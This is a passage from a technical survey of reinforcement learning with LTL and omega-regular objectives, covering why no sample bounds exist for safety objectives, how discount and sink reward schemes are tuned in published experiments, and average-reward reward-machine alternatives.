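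Alur and colleagues count a learner's mistakes instead of its samples. Suppose an algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 0.9, that it returns at most N policies that aren't ε-optimal. The risk can be made so small that, with probability at least 0.9, no failure occurs before the algorithm has returned 2N + 1 policies. The data then look as if they came from the third environment. For each of the two near-copies, most of the policies would have to be ε-optimal in it with probability at least 0.8. No policy is ε-optimal in both, so these two events are mutually exclusive, but their probabilities would add up to at least 1.6, which is impossible.

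The same three environments also rule out a guarantee for stopping rules that depend on the data. In Red and Green, a learner could wait for the first effective press and then stop. This doesn't work with the ledge and the platform. A rule that is certain to stop in every environment must stop in the third one, where nothing ever gives way. If the risk in the two near-copies is small enough, the rule will usually stop at the same point in them, with the same data, and return the same policy. That policy is wrong in one of the near-copies. "Train until the policy stops failing" therefore can't carry a guarantee for all environments, even if the user sets no limit on training time.

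### Why a cleverer reward doesn't help

These results arise because satisfaction probabilities can jump when transition probabilities change slightly. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is near-optimal in the environment itself. Safety objectives, unlike discounted rewards, are not robust.

For example, suppose a robot can walk along a ledge that never gives way or make a jump that always fails. Walking forever has a satisfaction probability of 1, and jumping has 0. Suppose also that a learner's model of this environment is off by one in a billion, so that each step along the ledge has that chance of failing and the jump has that chance of succeeding. In the model, walking forever has a satisfaction probability of 0 because the robot eventually falls, so the best policy is to jump at once. A learner that planned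 with this model would jump, and in the real environment it would always fail.

This limits what any translation into discounted rewards can do. Alur and colleagues first consider translations that choose only the rewards and the discount factor, without changing the environment or knowing its transition probabilities. They prove that for some reachability objectives, such as F goal, no such translation makes the best policy for the reward optimal for the objective in every environment with the given states and actions. Their proof uses transition probabilities that make the sure route to the goal so slow that a quicker route that sometimes fails earns more, as happened with the slow policy that always succeeds. Rewards that depend on the entire history have the same problem.

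The schemes for LDBAs are more flexible because they add automaton states or a rewarded sink. A translation from objectives to rewards is robust if every sufficiently good policy for the reward is near-optimal for the objective. For this broader class, Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of safety objectives into discounted rewards can be robust. A translation that doesn't use the transition probabilities must produce the same rewards for two environments whose probabilities differ by one in a billion. The discounted values are then almost equal, so a policy that is best in one environment is nearly best in the other, although the safety objective requires different policies.

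This doesn't contradict the threshold theorems, which choose ζ or γ separately for each environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities could at least preserve exactly optimal policies. Such a translation would still not give a PAC guarantee, because a learner with finitely many samples may return a policy that is only nearly optimal for the reward.

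### How existing learners behave as p falls

Yang and colleagues also measured how p affects existing algorithms. They combined five reward schemes (the fixed reward, the sink, the total reward, the ζ-biased discount and the two-discount scheme) with three learning algorithms. These were Q-learning, double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates to reduce overestimation, and SARSA, which updates towards the value of the action the learner actually takes next.

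They ran all 15 combinations on an environment like Red, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they repeated training until they could estimate the probability of getting a 0.1-optimal policy with a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

For each p, this probability rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grows, and the curve for a smaller p lies further to the right. The curves start at 0 probably because the software, Mungojerrie, mixes actions with equal values at random. At first, it therefore returns a policy that reaches the dock with probability 0.5, which isn't 0.1-optimal. A learner that instead guessed one button would be right half the time, so its curve would start at 0.5.

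A second experiment used a grid with traps, in which a move leaves the robot in place with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Yang and colleagues report similar results with up to 150,000 samples.

They describe the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of success as growing exponentially as p falls. This is misleading if it means exponential in 1/p. They spaced both p and the sample sizes by constant factors, so a straight line on those axes means that the number of samples is proportional to a power of 1/p and grows exponentially only in the number of steps along the p axis.

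The experiment can also show average growth of at most about (1/p)² across its range, because the sample sizes cover a factor of 10,000 while p falls by a factor of 100. Over the same range, the lower bound for δ = 0.1 rises in proportion to 1/p, from 16 to about 1,600 samples. The theorem holds even if growth is slow, because any growth without an upper limit rules out a bound for all p.

The experiment illustrates the theorem well but gives little information about how many samples a new task needs. Yang and colleagues changed the step sizes, exploration and episode length from their defaults so that all 15 combinations would converge within 100,000 samples. They could check this because they had built the environment and knew the best policy. Someone who doesn't know p doesn't know which curve applies, and can't tell from the training data alone whether the learner has reached its top.

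### What the theorem still allows

The theorem doesn't rule out convergence in each environment separately. In 2021, Alur and colleagues asked, as an open problem, whether any learner converges in this sense for all LTL objectives. Palasamudram and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Le and others with the first positive answer, and give a different algorithm.

One algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ and seeks a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of optimal, with a failure probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. The assumption may be wrong at first, but in every environment it holds from some stage on. After that, the argument is the same as for the staged learner with a generative model, so with probability 1 every policy from some stage on is optimal.

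In Red, the assumption becomes true at stage 20 if p is 10⁻⁶ and at stage 30 if p is 10⁻⁹. The algorithm reaches either stage without being given p, but a user who stops at stage 20 without knowing p can't tell whether the assumption has become true yet.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a sample bound for the surrogate objective at a fixed parameter setting. Yang and colleagues conjectured that all the surrogates in the literature have such a bound. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) then proved that a general condition guarantees one, and applied this result to the two-discount scheme.

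The condition is uniform continuity. An objective that gives each run a number is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. A learner can then ignore everything after step H and solve a finite-length problem. If a program can also approximate the objective's value to any accuracy, the learner can calculate H and the number of computing steps in advance. An LTL formula gives each run either 0 or 1, so it is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary. The two papers' conditions therefore hold for the same LTL formulas.

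The two-discount scheme meets the condition because whatever happens after H steps adds almost nothing once H is large enough. However, the method in the proof is impractical because it treats every possible history of H steps as a separate state. With γ = 0.99999 and an accuracy of 0.05, H is about 1.5 million, and the number of histories for 20 cells and four moves has nearly three million digits. The bounds for discounted Q-learning are far smaller.

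The same proof does not work for the sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues unless the learner also discounts every step, though Yang and colleagues say it does. As Alur and colleagues describe it, that scheme maximises the probability of reaching the sink, however long it takes. In Red and Green, a robot that reaches the dock takes accepting transitions forever, so it reaches the sink with probability 1 for every ζ below 1, while a robot in the pit never reaches it. The surrogate therefore equals the satisfaction probability, and the lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) applies to it too. Fixing ζ is therefore not enough to get a sample bound, and neither is fixing γ_B in the two-discount scheme if γ is 1.

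Discounting every step gives the surrogate a sample bound, but the unknown p then affects how much the bound is worth. Suppose that reaching the dock in Red has a value of 1 and every press costs a discount of γ. The value x of always pressing the red button satisfies

x = γ(p + (1 − p)x), which gives x = γp/(1 − γ + γp).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, x is about 0.0098. Always pressing the green button has value 0, so it is within 0.01 of the best policy for the surrogate. A learner can therefore satisfy its PAC guarantee for the surrogate with ε = 0.01 and still return a policy that always ends in the pit.

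The theorem also explains why no formula based on the environment's size alone can determine how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Suppose a user could calculate, from that size, a γ for which every policy's surrogate value was within ε/3 of its satisfaction probability. Learning the surrogate to within ε/3 would then give a policy within ε of the best for the LTL objective, which the theorem rules out. Yang and colleagues make the same connection in a footnote, noting that the critical parameter in the schemes of Hahn and of Bozkurt depends on the transition probabilities.

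### Whether such environments matter in practice

One could object that Red and Green were built to defeat a learner and that real tasks are easier. Alur and colleagues themselves note that existing algorithms often work well, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. Perez and colleagues argue that the number of states and actions is a poor measure of an environment's difficulty. On this view, the theorem shows only that a sample bound needs another parameter, such as how quickly runs settle into their permanent behaviour. Kearns and Singh made a similar argument for average rewards in 2002.

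Some evidence supports the objection. Palasamudram and colleagues tested a practical version of their algorithm on nine standard benchmarks, ten times each. In the median benchmark, the policies reached their final quality at stage 2. They also did so at stage 2 in the dining philosophers problem, a standard model of processes that compete for shared resources. But in that problem the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16, so good policies can appear long before a learner can show that they are good.

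But these benchmarks are limited evidence about unknown environments. They come with complete models, so the researchers could compare each policy with the true optimum. At least one, Zeroconf, is also a trivial test of learning, because the best possible probability of reaching the target is 0, so every policy is optimal.

The proof needs only one rare event with permanent consequences, such as a floorboard that gives way once in a million steps. People write safety objectives to guard against such events. A robot that takes one step per second would encounter this one after about 12 days on average, and an objective that requires the robot to avoid it forever also covers all the days after that. Someone who cares only about the first week can use a finitary objective, which does have a sample bound.

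Samples can't establish whether a new environment is one of the more favourable ones. A million crossings of the floorboard without an accident are almost as likely if the risk per crossing is one in a billion as if it is zero, yet over an infinite run these two risks lead to opposite results. A user who wants a guarantee that relies on favourable structure has to state that structure as an assumption, such as a minimum transition probability, and justify it with something other than the training data.

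## Choosing the discount factor by trial, and what that conceals

Published experiments with omega-regular objectives rarely state such an assumption. Since nobody can compute the threshold for ζ or γ without the transition probabilities, researchers pick a value, train, and check whether the policy is good. It often is on the usual benchmarks, but many researchers check it with software that uses the transition probabilities. Someone with a new environment can't do this because they don't have those probabilities.

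### The first experiments

Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in both experiments. In the smaller one, the robot must avoid unsafe cells until it reaches a safe cell that it can never leave. They trained for 100,000 episodes, each starting in a random state, and gradually lowered the step size and the rate of random actions from 1 to 0.001. They repeated the training 100 times and plotted the error of the value estimates against the number of episodes.

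This curve shows how much training the learner needs at a single setting of γ and γ_B. The task would be a weak test of γ_B even if other values were tried. In a safe cell, every step is accepting, so the value there is 1 for any γ_B. A run that enters an unsafe cell has collected almost no reward before that. The learner therefore never has to distinguish transient accepting states from permanent ones, which is the purpose of γ_B. The nursery task would be a better test, but the paper shows only the policy's moves in the four most visited of its 47 automaton states.

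Hahn and colleagues varied ζ in their 2018 paper, with five runs per value, in the environment with two chains where the satisfaction probability jumps from 0.5 to 1. The learned value of the starting state does not reveal this jump, because the good chain is worth 1 at every ζ, which makes the start worth about 1 whether the policy succeeds half the time or always. The estimate for the bad chain falls as ζ rises and reaches 0 at ζ = 0.9999, but a user would recognize this as an improvement only if they already knew the chain was bad. Hahn and colleagues found the jump with a model checker, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities from a complete description of the environment.

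Their other benchmarks provide little evidence about the threshold. In 19 of the 21, some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, so their theorem allows any ζ between 0 and 1. In the other two, the best policies satisfy it with probabilities 0.5 and 0.823. Good results on these benchmarks show that Q-learning works with the sink scheme, but not that a typical ζ is high enough for tasks in which even the best policy sometimes fails.

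### A search over 207,900 training runs

The comparison of reward schemes by Hahn and colleagues shows most clearly what tuning involves. For four schemes and eleven problems, they varied ζ, the exploration rate, the step size and its decay, and the number and length of episodes. They chose the values by hand and trained three times at each setting. The 207,900 runs took more than 100 days of processor time. Each combination of problem and scheme took an average of 1,575 settings and more than two days of processor time. The training times they report, from 0.04 to 68 seconds, are for the fastest acceptable setting and exclude the search.

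Settings were selected in two stages. The first stage used only information available to a model-free learner. It kept the settings whose learned value for the starting state was within 5% of the highest achievable reward, which was itself estimated from the learned values. The second stage used the model checker to keep only settings whose policies had a satisfaction probability within 1% of the best. A user without a model could run only the first stage, and so would also keep the settings that the second stage removed.

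| Scheme | Problems (of 11) where the fastest setting from the first stage failed the second |
|---|---|
| Sink | 6 |
| Total reward | 7 |
| ζ-biased discount | 2 |
| Fixed reward | 0 |

In 15 of 44 cases, then, a setting looked acceptable from the learned values but failed when its policy was model-checked. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the fastest setting usually involves little training, and a careful user would train for longer. Some of the failing policies may also have missed the 1% limit only narrowly.

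In the risk-reward example, the fixed reward passed only because Q-learning had not converged, so its zero does not count in its favour. Selecting by learned value has another weakness, which Hahn and colleagues acknowledge. If Q-learning overestimates, the settings with the highest values are the ones that overestimate most.

Hahn and colleagues add that discount factors below their usual 0.99999 gave very similar results, but they don't give figures.

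### Eventual discounting in practice

Voloshin and colleagues bounded the loss under eventual discounting by 2 log(1/γ) · O_max, where O_max is the largest average number of accepting visits on failed runs. In their experiments with Q-learning, γ was 0.95 for two tasks in a continuous plane, 0.99 for a small grid called Minecraft and 0.999 for a version of Pacman. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which at these settings requires O_max to be below about 10, 50 and 500 respectively.

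That is hard to check in Pacman. The agent has to collect food and then avoid a ghost forever, so once it has the food, every step counts as an accepting visit until the ghost catches it. Whether the bound is meaningful depends on whether some policy survives for 500 steps on average before it is caught, and training can't show this because episodes end after 100 steps.

Voloshin and colleagues also argue that O_max is finite on any computer, because finite precision leaves only finitely many policies. This is true, but O_max can still be too large for the argument to help much. A single-precision number can be as small as 10⁻³⁸, and a policy that leaves a safe loop with that probability at each step makes about 10³⁸ accepting visits before leaving.

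They trained with ten random seeds per task and report no sweep of γ. For continuous environments, they call computing a trained policy's satisfaction probability an open problem, and they judge its behaviour from plotted trajectories. The trajectories look right, with the agent settling in the yellow zone or driving around the track, but they show only finite stretches of behaviour, and the longest training episodes had 500 steps.

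The paper's main practical contribution is a way to make more updates from each environment step. The learner knows the automaton completely, so after one step it can work out what would have happened from every automaton state and learn from all of these transitions. With the 47-state automaton of the nursery task, one step would give at least 47 updates. Learning was faster in all but one of the paper's environments. However, the extra updates contain no new information about the environment. If the robot has never slipped on a certain cell, repeating the update for 47 automaton states doesn't reveal that it can slip there. Sample counts should therefore refer to environment steps, not updates.

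### A formula for the parameters

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, tried to replace guessing with a rule. They extend the two-discount scheme with a counter for the accepting states that a run has visited. Each accepting visit pays a reward R of at most U and discounts everything later by 1 − R, and all other steps discount by γ. In their experiments R grows with the counter until it reaches U, so early accepting states, which are more likely to be transient, pay little. If R is always U, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U. The rule is

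U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D).

Here C is the average number of accepting states on a failed run, D is the average number of non-accepting states before a successful run enters its final component, and N is the average number of steps between accepting states in that component. They say the rule is generally sufficient if the best policy beats the next best by about 0.5.

The rule isn't sufficient even in the paper's own example. A robot can go up into a corridor with nine accepting cells and a dead end, or down to a gate. The gate lets it through to a distant accepting cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it to a cell where it violates the objective. With C and D about 10 and N = 1, the rule gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Suppose the reward in every accepting state is U, which the paper's theorem permits. The corridor then has a value of at least 0.55, while the route through the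 gate takes ten non-accepting steps and has a value of at most 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.48. A learner that solved this problem exactly would choose the corridor, where the robot always fails the objective.

At these settings, the inequalities in the proof guarantee only that a policy that always succeeds is worth at least about 0.36 and that one that always fails is worth at most about 0.65, so they don't rule out the failing policy ranking higher. The experiments used γ = 0.99, where the gate is worth about 0.72 and the ranking is correct.

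A user also has to know C, D and N. Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding C and D by |S|/p_min, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and N by |S|. These bounds don't hold in general. For example, the robot that falls only after six slips in a row makes about 1.1 million accepting transitions before falling, in an environment where |S|/p_min is 90.

Their experiments are nevertheless more informative about the parameters than most. They trained 100 times per setting and had the model checker PRISM evaluate the policy every 10,000 steps. On the gate task, they varied one parameter at a time from a baseline of U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Training still converged to the best policy with U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, but not with U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9. The gate task is a meaningful test of the threshold because its best policy succeeds only 80% of the time and its corridor is full of transient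 accepting states.

They conclude that cautious values are safe even for a user who knows little about the environment. This holds for the gate task, where the final cell is accepting at every step. But with 20-step laps, U = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 reduce the value of a perfect loop to 0.05, so a policy that often fails but collects reward quickly could easily rank higher. Lowering U is therefore safe only if γ is raised too.

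In the comparison with earlier methods, Shao and Kwiatkowska ran the method of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, although the original experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. Shao and Kwiatkowska's learning curves therefore compare the methods at particular parameter values, and the ranking could change with other values.

### Methods for many formulas

In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate train one neural network to follow formulas it has not seen. They find the paths through an LDBA that lead to an accepting loop, and describe each path as a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. They train the network on such sequences. For a new formula, the agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value.

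They state a version of the eventual-discounting bound but then discount every step, because eventual discounting gives the same return to a fast policy and a slow one. With every step discounted at γ = 0.99, a route that reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.9 has an expected return of 0.81, higher than the 0.74 for a route that always reaches it in 30 steps. They acknowledge that the resulting policies need not have the highest satisfaction probability, but expect it to be high. They add that their method also works with eventual discounting.

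This objective is the fixed reward for accepting states. A γ close enough to 1 still ranks policies correctly for F goal, where the accepting state is permanent, but there may be no such γ for a patrol like the nursery task, as the risk-reward example shows. Someone who uses the method this way has measured success rates but no threshold theorem, however close γ is to 1.

The more recent *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* combines a counter for accepting states with a theorem on choosing the parameters, and still uses probabilistic model checkers to evaluate the trained policies.

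| Experiment | Parameters | Training runs per setting | Effect of the discount | How they judged the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bozkurt and colleagues, safe cells | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 100 | Not reported | Error of the value estimates |
| Hahn and colleagues, two chains | ζ up to 0.9999 | 5 | Full curve for ζ | Model checker |
| Hahn and colleagues, grid search | γ = 0.99999, many ζ | 3 | One remark on lower γ | Learned value, then model checker |
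| Voloshin and colleagues, Q-learning | γ from 0.95 to 0.999 | 10 | Not reported | Learning curves and trajectories |
| Shao and Kwiatkowska | U = 0.1, γ = 0.99 | 100 | Tested on one task | Model checker |

### When the model checker picks the setting

A model checker works from a file that lists every transition of the environment with its probability. For example, the file that Shao and Kwiatkowska print for the gate task includes the gate's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Standard software can compute the best policy directly from such a file, without any learning.

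Model checking is the best method available for measuring how well an algorithm works, because it is exact and covers infinite runs, which no simulation can do. The problem begins when the results are also used to choose ζ. Someone who raises ζ until the model checker reports a good policy has used the environment's transition probabilities to choose it. The learner still stores no model, so the algorithm is model-free in the usual sense, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that it finds the best policy in an unknown environment.

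The learner gets only one number from the model in this way, but for these objectives that number can matter a great deal. The proof that no sample bound exists depends on the user having no lower bound on the transition probabilities, and knowing that a given ζ is high enough provides the same kind of information.

It is hard to say how often this has influenced published results. Hahn and colleagues describe their selection in full, and Shao and Kwiatkowska recommend PRISM for tuning as well as for comparing algorithms. Of the experiments in the table, only the grid search comes with the number of settings tried, so a reader of the others can't tell whether γ = 0.99 was the first value tried or one of several.

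Users can reasonably start with settings that worked on benchmarks. But the threshold depends on how often failed runs pass accepting transitions in the new environment, and benchmarks in which the best policy never fails provide little information about that.

### Tuning on rollouts

A user without a model can still tune the discount factor by running each trained policy in the simulator and counting successes, provided the samples from these test runs, called rollouts, are included in the total sample count. This is standard practice in ordinary discounted learning, where it works well because a long rollout gives the return almost exactly.

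Their number is easy to calculate. Suppose a user tries m settings and wants every estimated success rate to be within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, each setting needs

ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²)

rollouts. For 20 settings and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 1,340 each and 27,000 in total. With 1,000 steps per rollout, the tuning costs 27 million steps, compared with at most 100 million for training in the nursery experiment. For 1,575 settings it would take about 3.5 million rollouts. The setting with the best estimate is then within 0.1 of the best one tried.

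However, "success" here must be something a finite rollout can show, such as completing 50 laps without entering the danger zone, so the guarantee covers only this finitary objective. If 1,340 fresh rollouts of 50 laps all succeed, the user can be 95% confident that the policy fails on fewer than about one lap in 22,000. (This assumes that each lap starts in the same product state, so that the laps are independent.) A mission of 1,000 laps would then succeed with probability at least about 0.956. But if the true risk is one lap in a million, the policy satisfies the original objective with probability 0.

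The mistakes that a low ζ causes are particularly hard to detect from the rollouts. Take a policy that is optimal for the sink scheme at some ζ, and let v* be the maximum satisfaction probability.

1. The policy reaches the sink with probability at least v*, since the best policy for the objective does.
2. A run with fewer than k accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability at most 1 − ζᵏ.
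3. The policy must therefore complete at least k accepting transitions with probability at least v* − (1 − ζᵏ).

With ζ = 0.9999 and k = 50, the last term is about 0.005. Even if the policy always fails eventually, it completes 50 laps with probability at least v* − 0.005, so it is hard to distinguish from the best policy in a 50-lap test. Voloshin and colleagues similarly note, informally, that when their method fails, it picks a policy "difficult to differentiate from a successful one".

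Rollouts are much better at catching errors caused by too little training, because a half-trained policy often fails early. As a user raises ζ and trains for longer, the remaining failures move further into the future and eventually beyond the end of the test. Those failures don't matter if the task ends after 50 laps, but if the objective contains "always" or "again and again", the user should expect a perfect test result whether or not the policy eventually fails.

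### Checks that need no model

Several checks are still useful, especially in combination. A good first check is to train at several values of ζ, such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, with more samples at the higher values. A run with K accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᴷ, which never increases with ζ, so the optimal value cannot increase either. If the learned value is higher at the larger of two ζ values, at least one of the two training runs has not converged. If it is lower and both have converged, some of the value at the smaller ζ came from transient accepting transitions.

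With two discount factors, the user should change one at a time. Raising γ can only increase the true value of the surrogate, and raising γ_B can only reduce it. If raising γ increases the value a lot, the time spent between accepting states is reducing the value.

The value can stay nearly constant across the sweep even when ζ is too low. On the ledge where every step is accepting, a fall risk of two in a million per step gives values of 1.000, 0.998 and 0.980 at ζ = 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. The learner returns the same policy at all three settings, and that policy eventually falls with probability 1.

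Comparing the learned value with the success rate in rollouts can expose other problems. The rollouts should run without the sink, because otherwise they only reproduce the surrogate. In the environment with two chains, a learned value of 1 and a success rate of one half would reveal the tie. A learned value above the theoretical maximum (1 for the sink, 1/(1 − ζ) for the total reward) shows overestimation without any rollouts.

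A learned value below the success rate is less worrying. With γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a loop that always succeeds but takes 20 steps per lap has a value of only about 0.39. The policy is fine, but the user can't read its value as a probability, and the learner may be rejecting slow policies in favor of faster ones that succeed less often.

The comparison depends on the length of the rollouts. With a fall risk of 0.002 per step and ζ = 0.99, the ledge has a value of 0.835. After 100 steps, 82% of the robots are still on it, which seems to confirm the value. After 1,000 steps, 14% are left, and after 3,000 almost none. A success rate that keeps falling as rollouts get longer is strong evidence of a leak in an apparently accepting loop. Rollouts need several times 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions to have a fair chance of revealing a leak, which is several hundred at ζ = 0.99 and tens of thousands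 at ζ = 0.9999. Rollouts of that length can still miss a leak if it is rare enough.

In one case, a single rollout is enough to determine whether a policy satisfies the objective. The Minecraft grid of Voloshin and colleagues has 100 cells and no randomness, so a deterministic policy must return to an earlier product state within a few hundred steps and then repeat the same loop forever. If the loop contains an accepting transition, the policy satisfies the objective with certainty. However, the user has to know that the environment is deterministic, which no number of rollouts can establish.

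Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether learning is stable. If one run in five produces a bad policy, three runs will all look good about half the time, and ten runs about 11% of the time. Averaging can also hide failures, since a mean satisfaction probability of 0.9 may come from ten policies near 0.9 or from nine perfect ones and one that always fails. More seeds cannot reveal that ζ is below the threshold, because every run that converges then returns a wrong policy and the results agree closely.

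### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a claim about a trained policy only if they know how the researchers chose the setting and what they measured. A paper should therefore include:

- the reward scheme and all of its parameters, including any discount on ordinary steps
- the step sizes, exploration rates and initial values, and how the software handles the end of an episode
- the number of settings tried, the rule for choosing among them, and whether a model checker or a known answer played any part in the choice
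- the total number of environment steps, including those for tuning and testing
- results for lower and higher values of the discount parameters, on at least one task where the best policy sometimes fails and failed runs pass many accepting transitions
- the satisfaction probability or success rate for each seed, and not only the average
- for rollouts, their number and length, the number of accepting transitions in each, and an upper confidence limit on the failure rate per lap or per step

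## Replacing the discount by an average reward

Since so much depends on how close the discount parameters are to 1, one alternative is to drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step. Averaging the number of accepting transitions does not work in general because, as in the risk-reward example, a policy that sometimes fails can take accepting transitions more often than one that always succeeds.

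The average reward of a policy, also called its limit-average reward or mean payoff, is the limit, as T goes to infinity, of its expected total reward over T steps divided by T. The rewards in the first million steps don't affect this limit, so a policy loses nothing by starting to collect reward late.

### Why the reward needs a memory

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, showed how to translate any omega-regular objective into an average reward, with no parameter to tune. Any policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective, whatever the transition probabilities are. They also proved that the reward can't depend on the current transition alone.

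A version of their example shows why. A robot in a hall has to charge infinitely often, and it has two options:

- **Enter the bay.** With probability r it gets into a charging bay, where it charges at every step. Otherwise it ends up locked in a storeroom forever.
- **Wait.** At each step it moves to a second charger with probability q and then comes back. Otherwise it stays in the hall.

If r = 1 and q = 0, entering the bay always meets the objective and waiting never does, so the reward per step must be higher for charging in the bay than for waiting in the hall. If r is slightly below 1 and q slightly above 0, waiting meets the objective with probability 1, which is better than entering the bay. But a robot that waits spends almost all its time in the hall, so its average reward is still lower. No fixed reward is right in both cases. The automaton's state doesn't help either, because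 it only shows whether the robot has just charged.

If q is above 0, however, a waiting robot eventually reaches the second charger. A reward function with memory can give zero reward for waiting until then, and the full amount afterwards.

### What the reward machine remembers

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the run and gives a reward at each step. Le and colleagues first build one for a learner that knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. They use a deterministic Rabin automaton and look for accepting end components of the product MDP.

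Paying 1 for every step inside such a component would be too generous, since a robot could stay in one part of it and never do what the objective requires. They therefore use smaller components that allow exactly one action in each state. A robot that keeps taking the allowed actions visits every state of the component infinitely often, and so meets the objective. The machine follows three rules:

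1. List enough of these simple components to cover every state that belongs to one. Assign to each covered state the action from the first component on the list that contains it.
2. Pay 1 for each step from a covered state and 0 for all other steps.
3. If the robot takes a different action in a covered state, pay 0 from then on.

A run then has an average reward of 1 if it settles in a listed component and 0 otherwise, regardless of how often it takes accepting transitions.

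In the general case, the learner doesn't know which transitions are possible, so the machine has to find out during the run. Its state has three parts:

- the state of the Rabin automaton
- the set E of all product transitions seen so far in the run, from which it computes the simple components
- a flag that shows whether the robot has departed from its assigned action

A new transition clears the flag, because it can change the components and therefore the assigned actions.

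The machine may temporarily give rewards for a component that has an exit the robot hasn't seen yet. But a robot that stays there repeats the same actions forever, so it finds the exit with probability 1, and the machine then stops giving those rewards. It gives only a finite number of rewards by mistake, so they don't change the average, although they would change a discounted sum.

The proof shows that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the best values of the two are equal. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues had proved that no translation into discounted rewards has this property for safety objectives. They had also ruled out reward machines that take only transition labels as input, so E has to record the environment's states.

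The drawback is the number of possible values of E. In the simplified nursery, with 60 product states, four moves and up to three outcomes per move, there are up to 720 transitions and so 2⁷²⁰ possible sets, more than 10²¹⁶. A run can't produce all of them, but Q-learning would still need separate values for every set it might encounter. E also amounts to a model of the environment, which a model-free learner avoids storing. If the user already knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the Rabin automaton.

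### A sequence of discounted problems

To learn a policy for this reward, Le and colleagues bring the discount back. In stage k, their algorithm calls any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with

γ = 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

As γ approaches 1, each policy's discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches its average reward. The argument for the earlier staged learner with a generative model therefore also applies here, so with probability 1, every policy from some stage on is optimal.

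This settled the convergence question that Alur and colleagues had left open in 2021. The reward machine also settled another of their open questions, whether omega-regular objectives have an optimality-preserving translation into average reward.

The theorem gives no rate, because the stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the unknown transition probabilities. No PAC algorithm exists for average reward in unrestricted environments either. At the best possible rate for discounted problems, stage k needs about k⁵ samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. The schedule reaches γ = 0.99999, the usual value in experiments, only at stage 100,000, which alone needs about 10²⁵ samples per pair. Reusing samples from earlier stages would help, as Le and colleagues suggest, but they ran no experiments.

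### Learning in a single run

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller reward machine for a restricted class of problems. Its learner also works in one uninterrupted run, so nobody has to return the robot to its starting state.

The environment must be communicating, meaning that the robot can reach any state from any other under some policy. This excludes traps such as the nursery's danger zone. The objective must be an absolute liveness objective, meaning that if a run meets it, the same run with any finite stretch added at the start meets it too. GF charger, FG dock and F goal qualify, but G ¬danger does not. The method also covers weakly communicating environments, which may have additional states that every policy eventually leaves for good. In that case, a run that meets the objective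 must also still meet it after any finite stretch is removed from the start, which rules out F goal.

Under these conditions, the best satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1, because a robot that can meet the objective can reach a suitable end component from anywhere. The conflict in the risk-reward example disappears, and a reward of 1 for each accepting transition works. But the sink scheme also has no threshold for these problems, and any ζ between 0 and 1 is faithful in theory. The average reward therefore doesn't solve the cases where ζ was hardest to choose.

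The automaton can still get stuck even if the robot can't. After a wrong jump, an LDBA can't return to its initial part, so a single run would never recover. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state, leaves the robot where it is and gives a negative reward c. A run that resets only finitely often still meets the objective if the part after the last reset does, because adding a finite prefix doesn't affect whether the objective is met.

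The penalty has to be harsh enough. Suppose the objective is FG indoors ∧ GF charger. One policy circles the house and passes a charger every 100 steps, for an average reward of 0.01. Another sits at a charger on the doorstep, where it charges at every step but rolls outside with probability p. Each time it does, the automaton has to reset. Ignoring the few steps this takes, the doorstep policy has an average reward of about

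1 + pc.

The doorstep policy ranks below the safe policy only if the penalty is larger than about 0.99/p, which is 990 for p = 0.001 and 990,000 for p = 10⁻⁶. With a smaller penalty, the learner chooses the doorstep, where the satisfaction probability is 0. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty exists for every environment, but their formula for it uses the lowest long-run frequency of resets among all memoryless policies that reset forever, which a user can't calculate without knowing the transition probabilities.

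For learning they use Differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. After each step it computes

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

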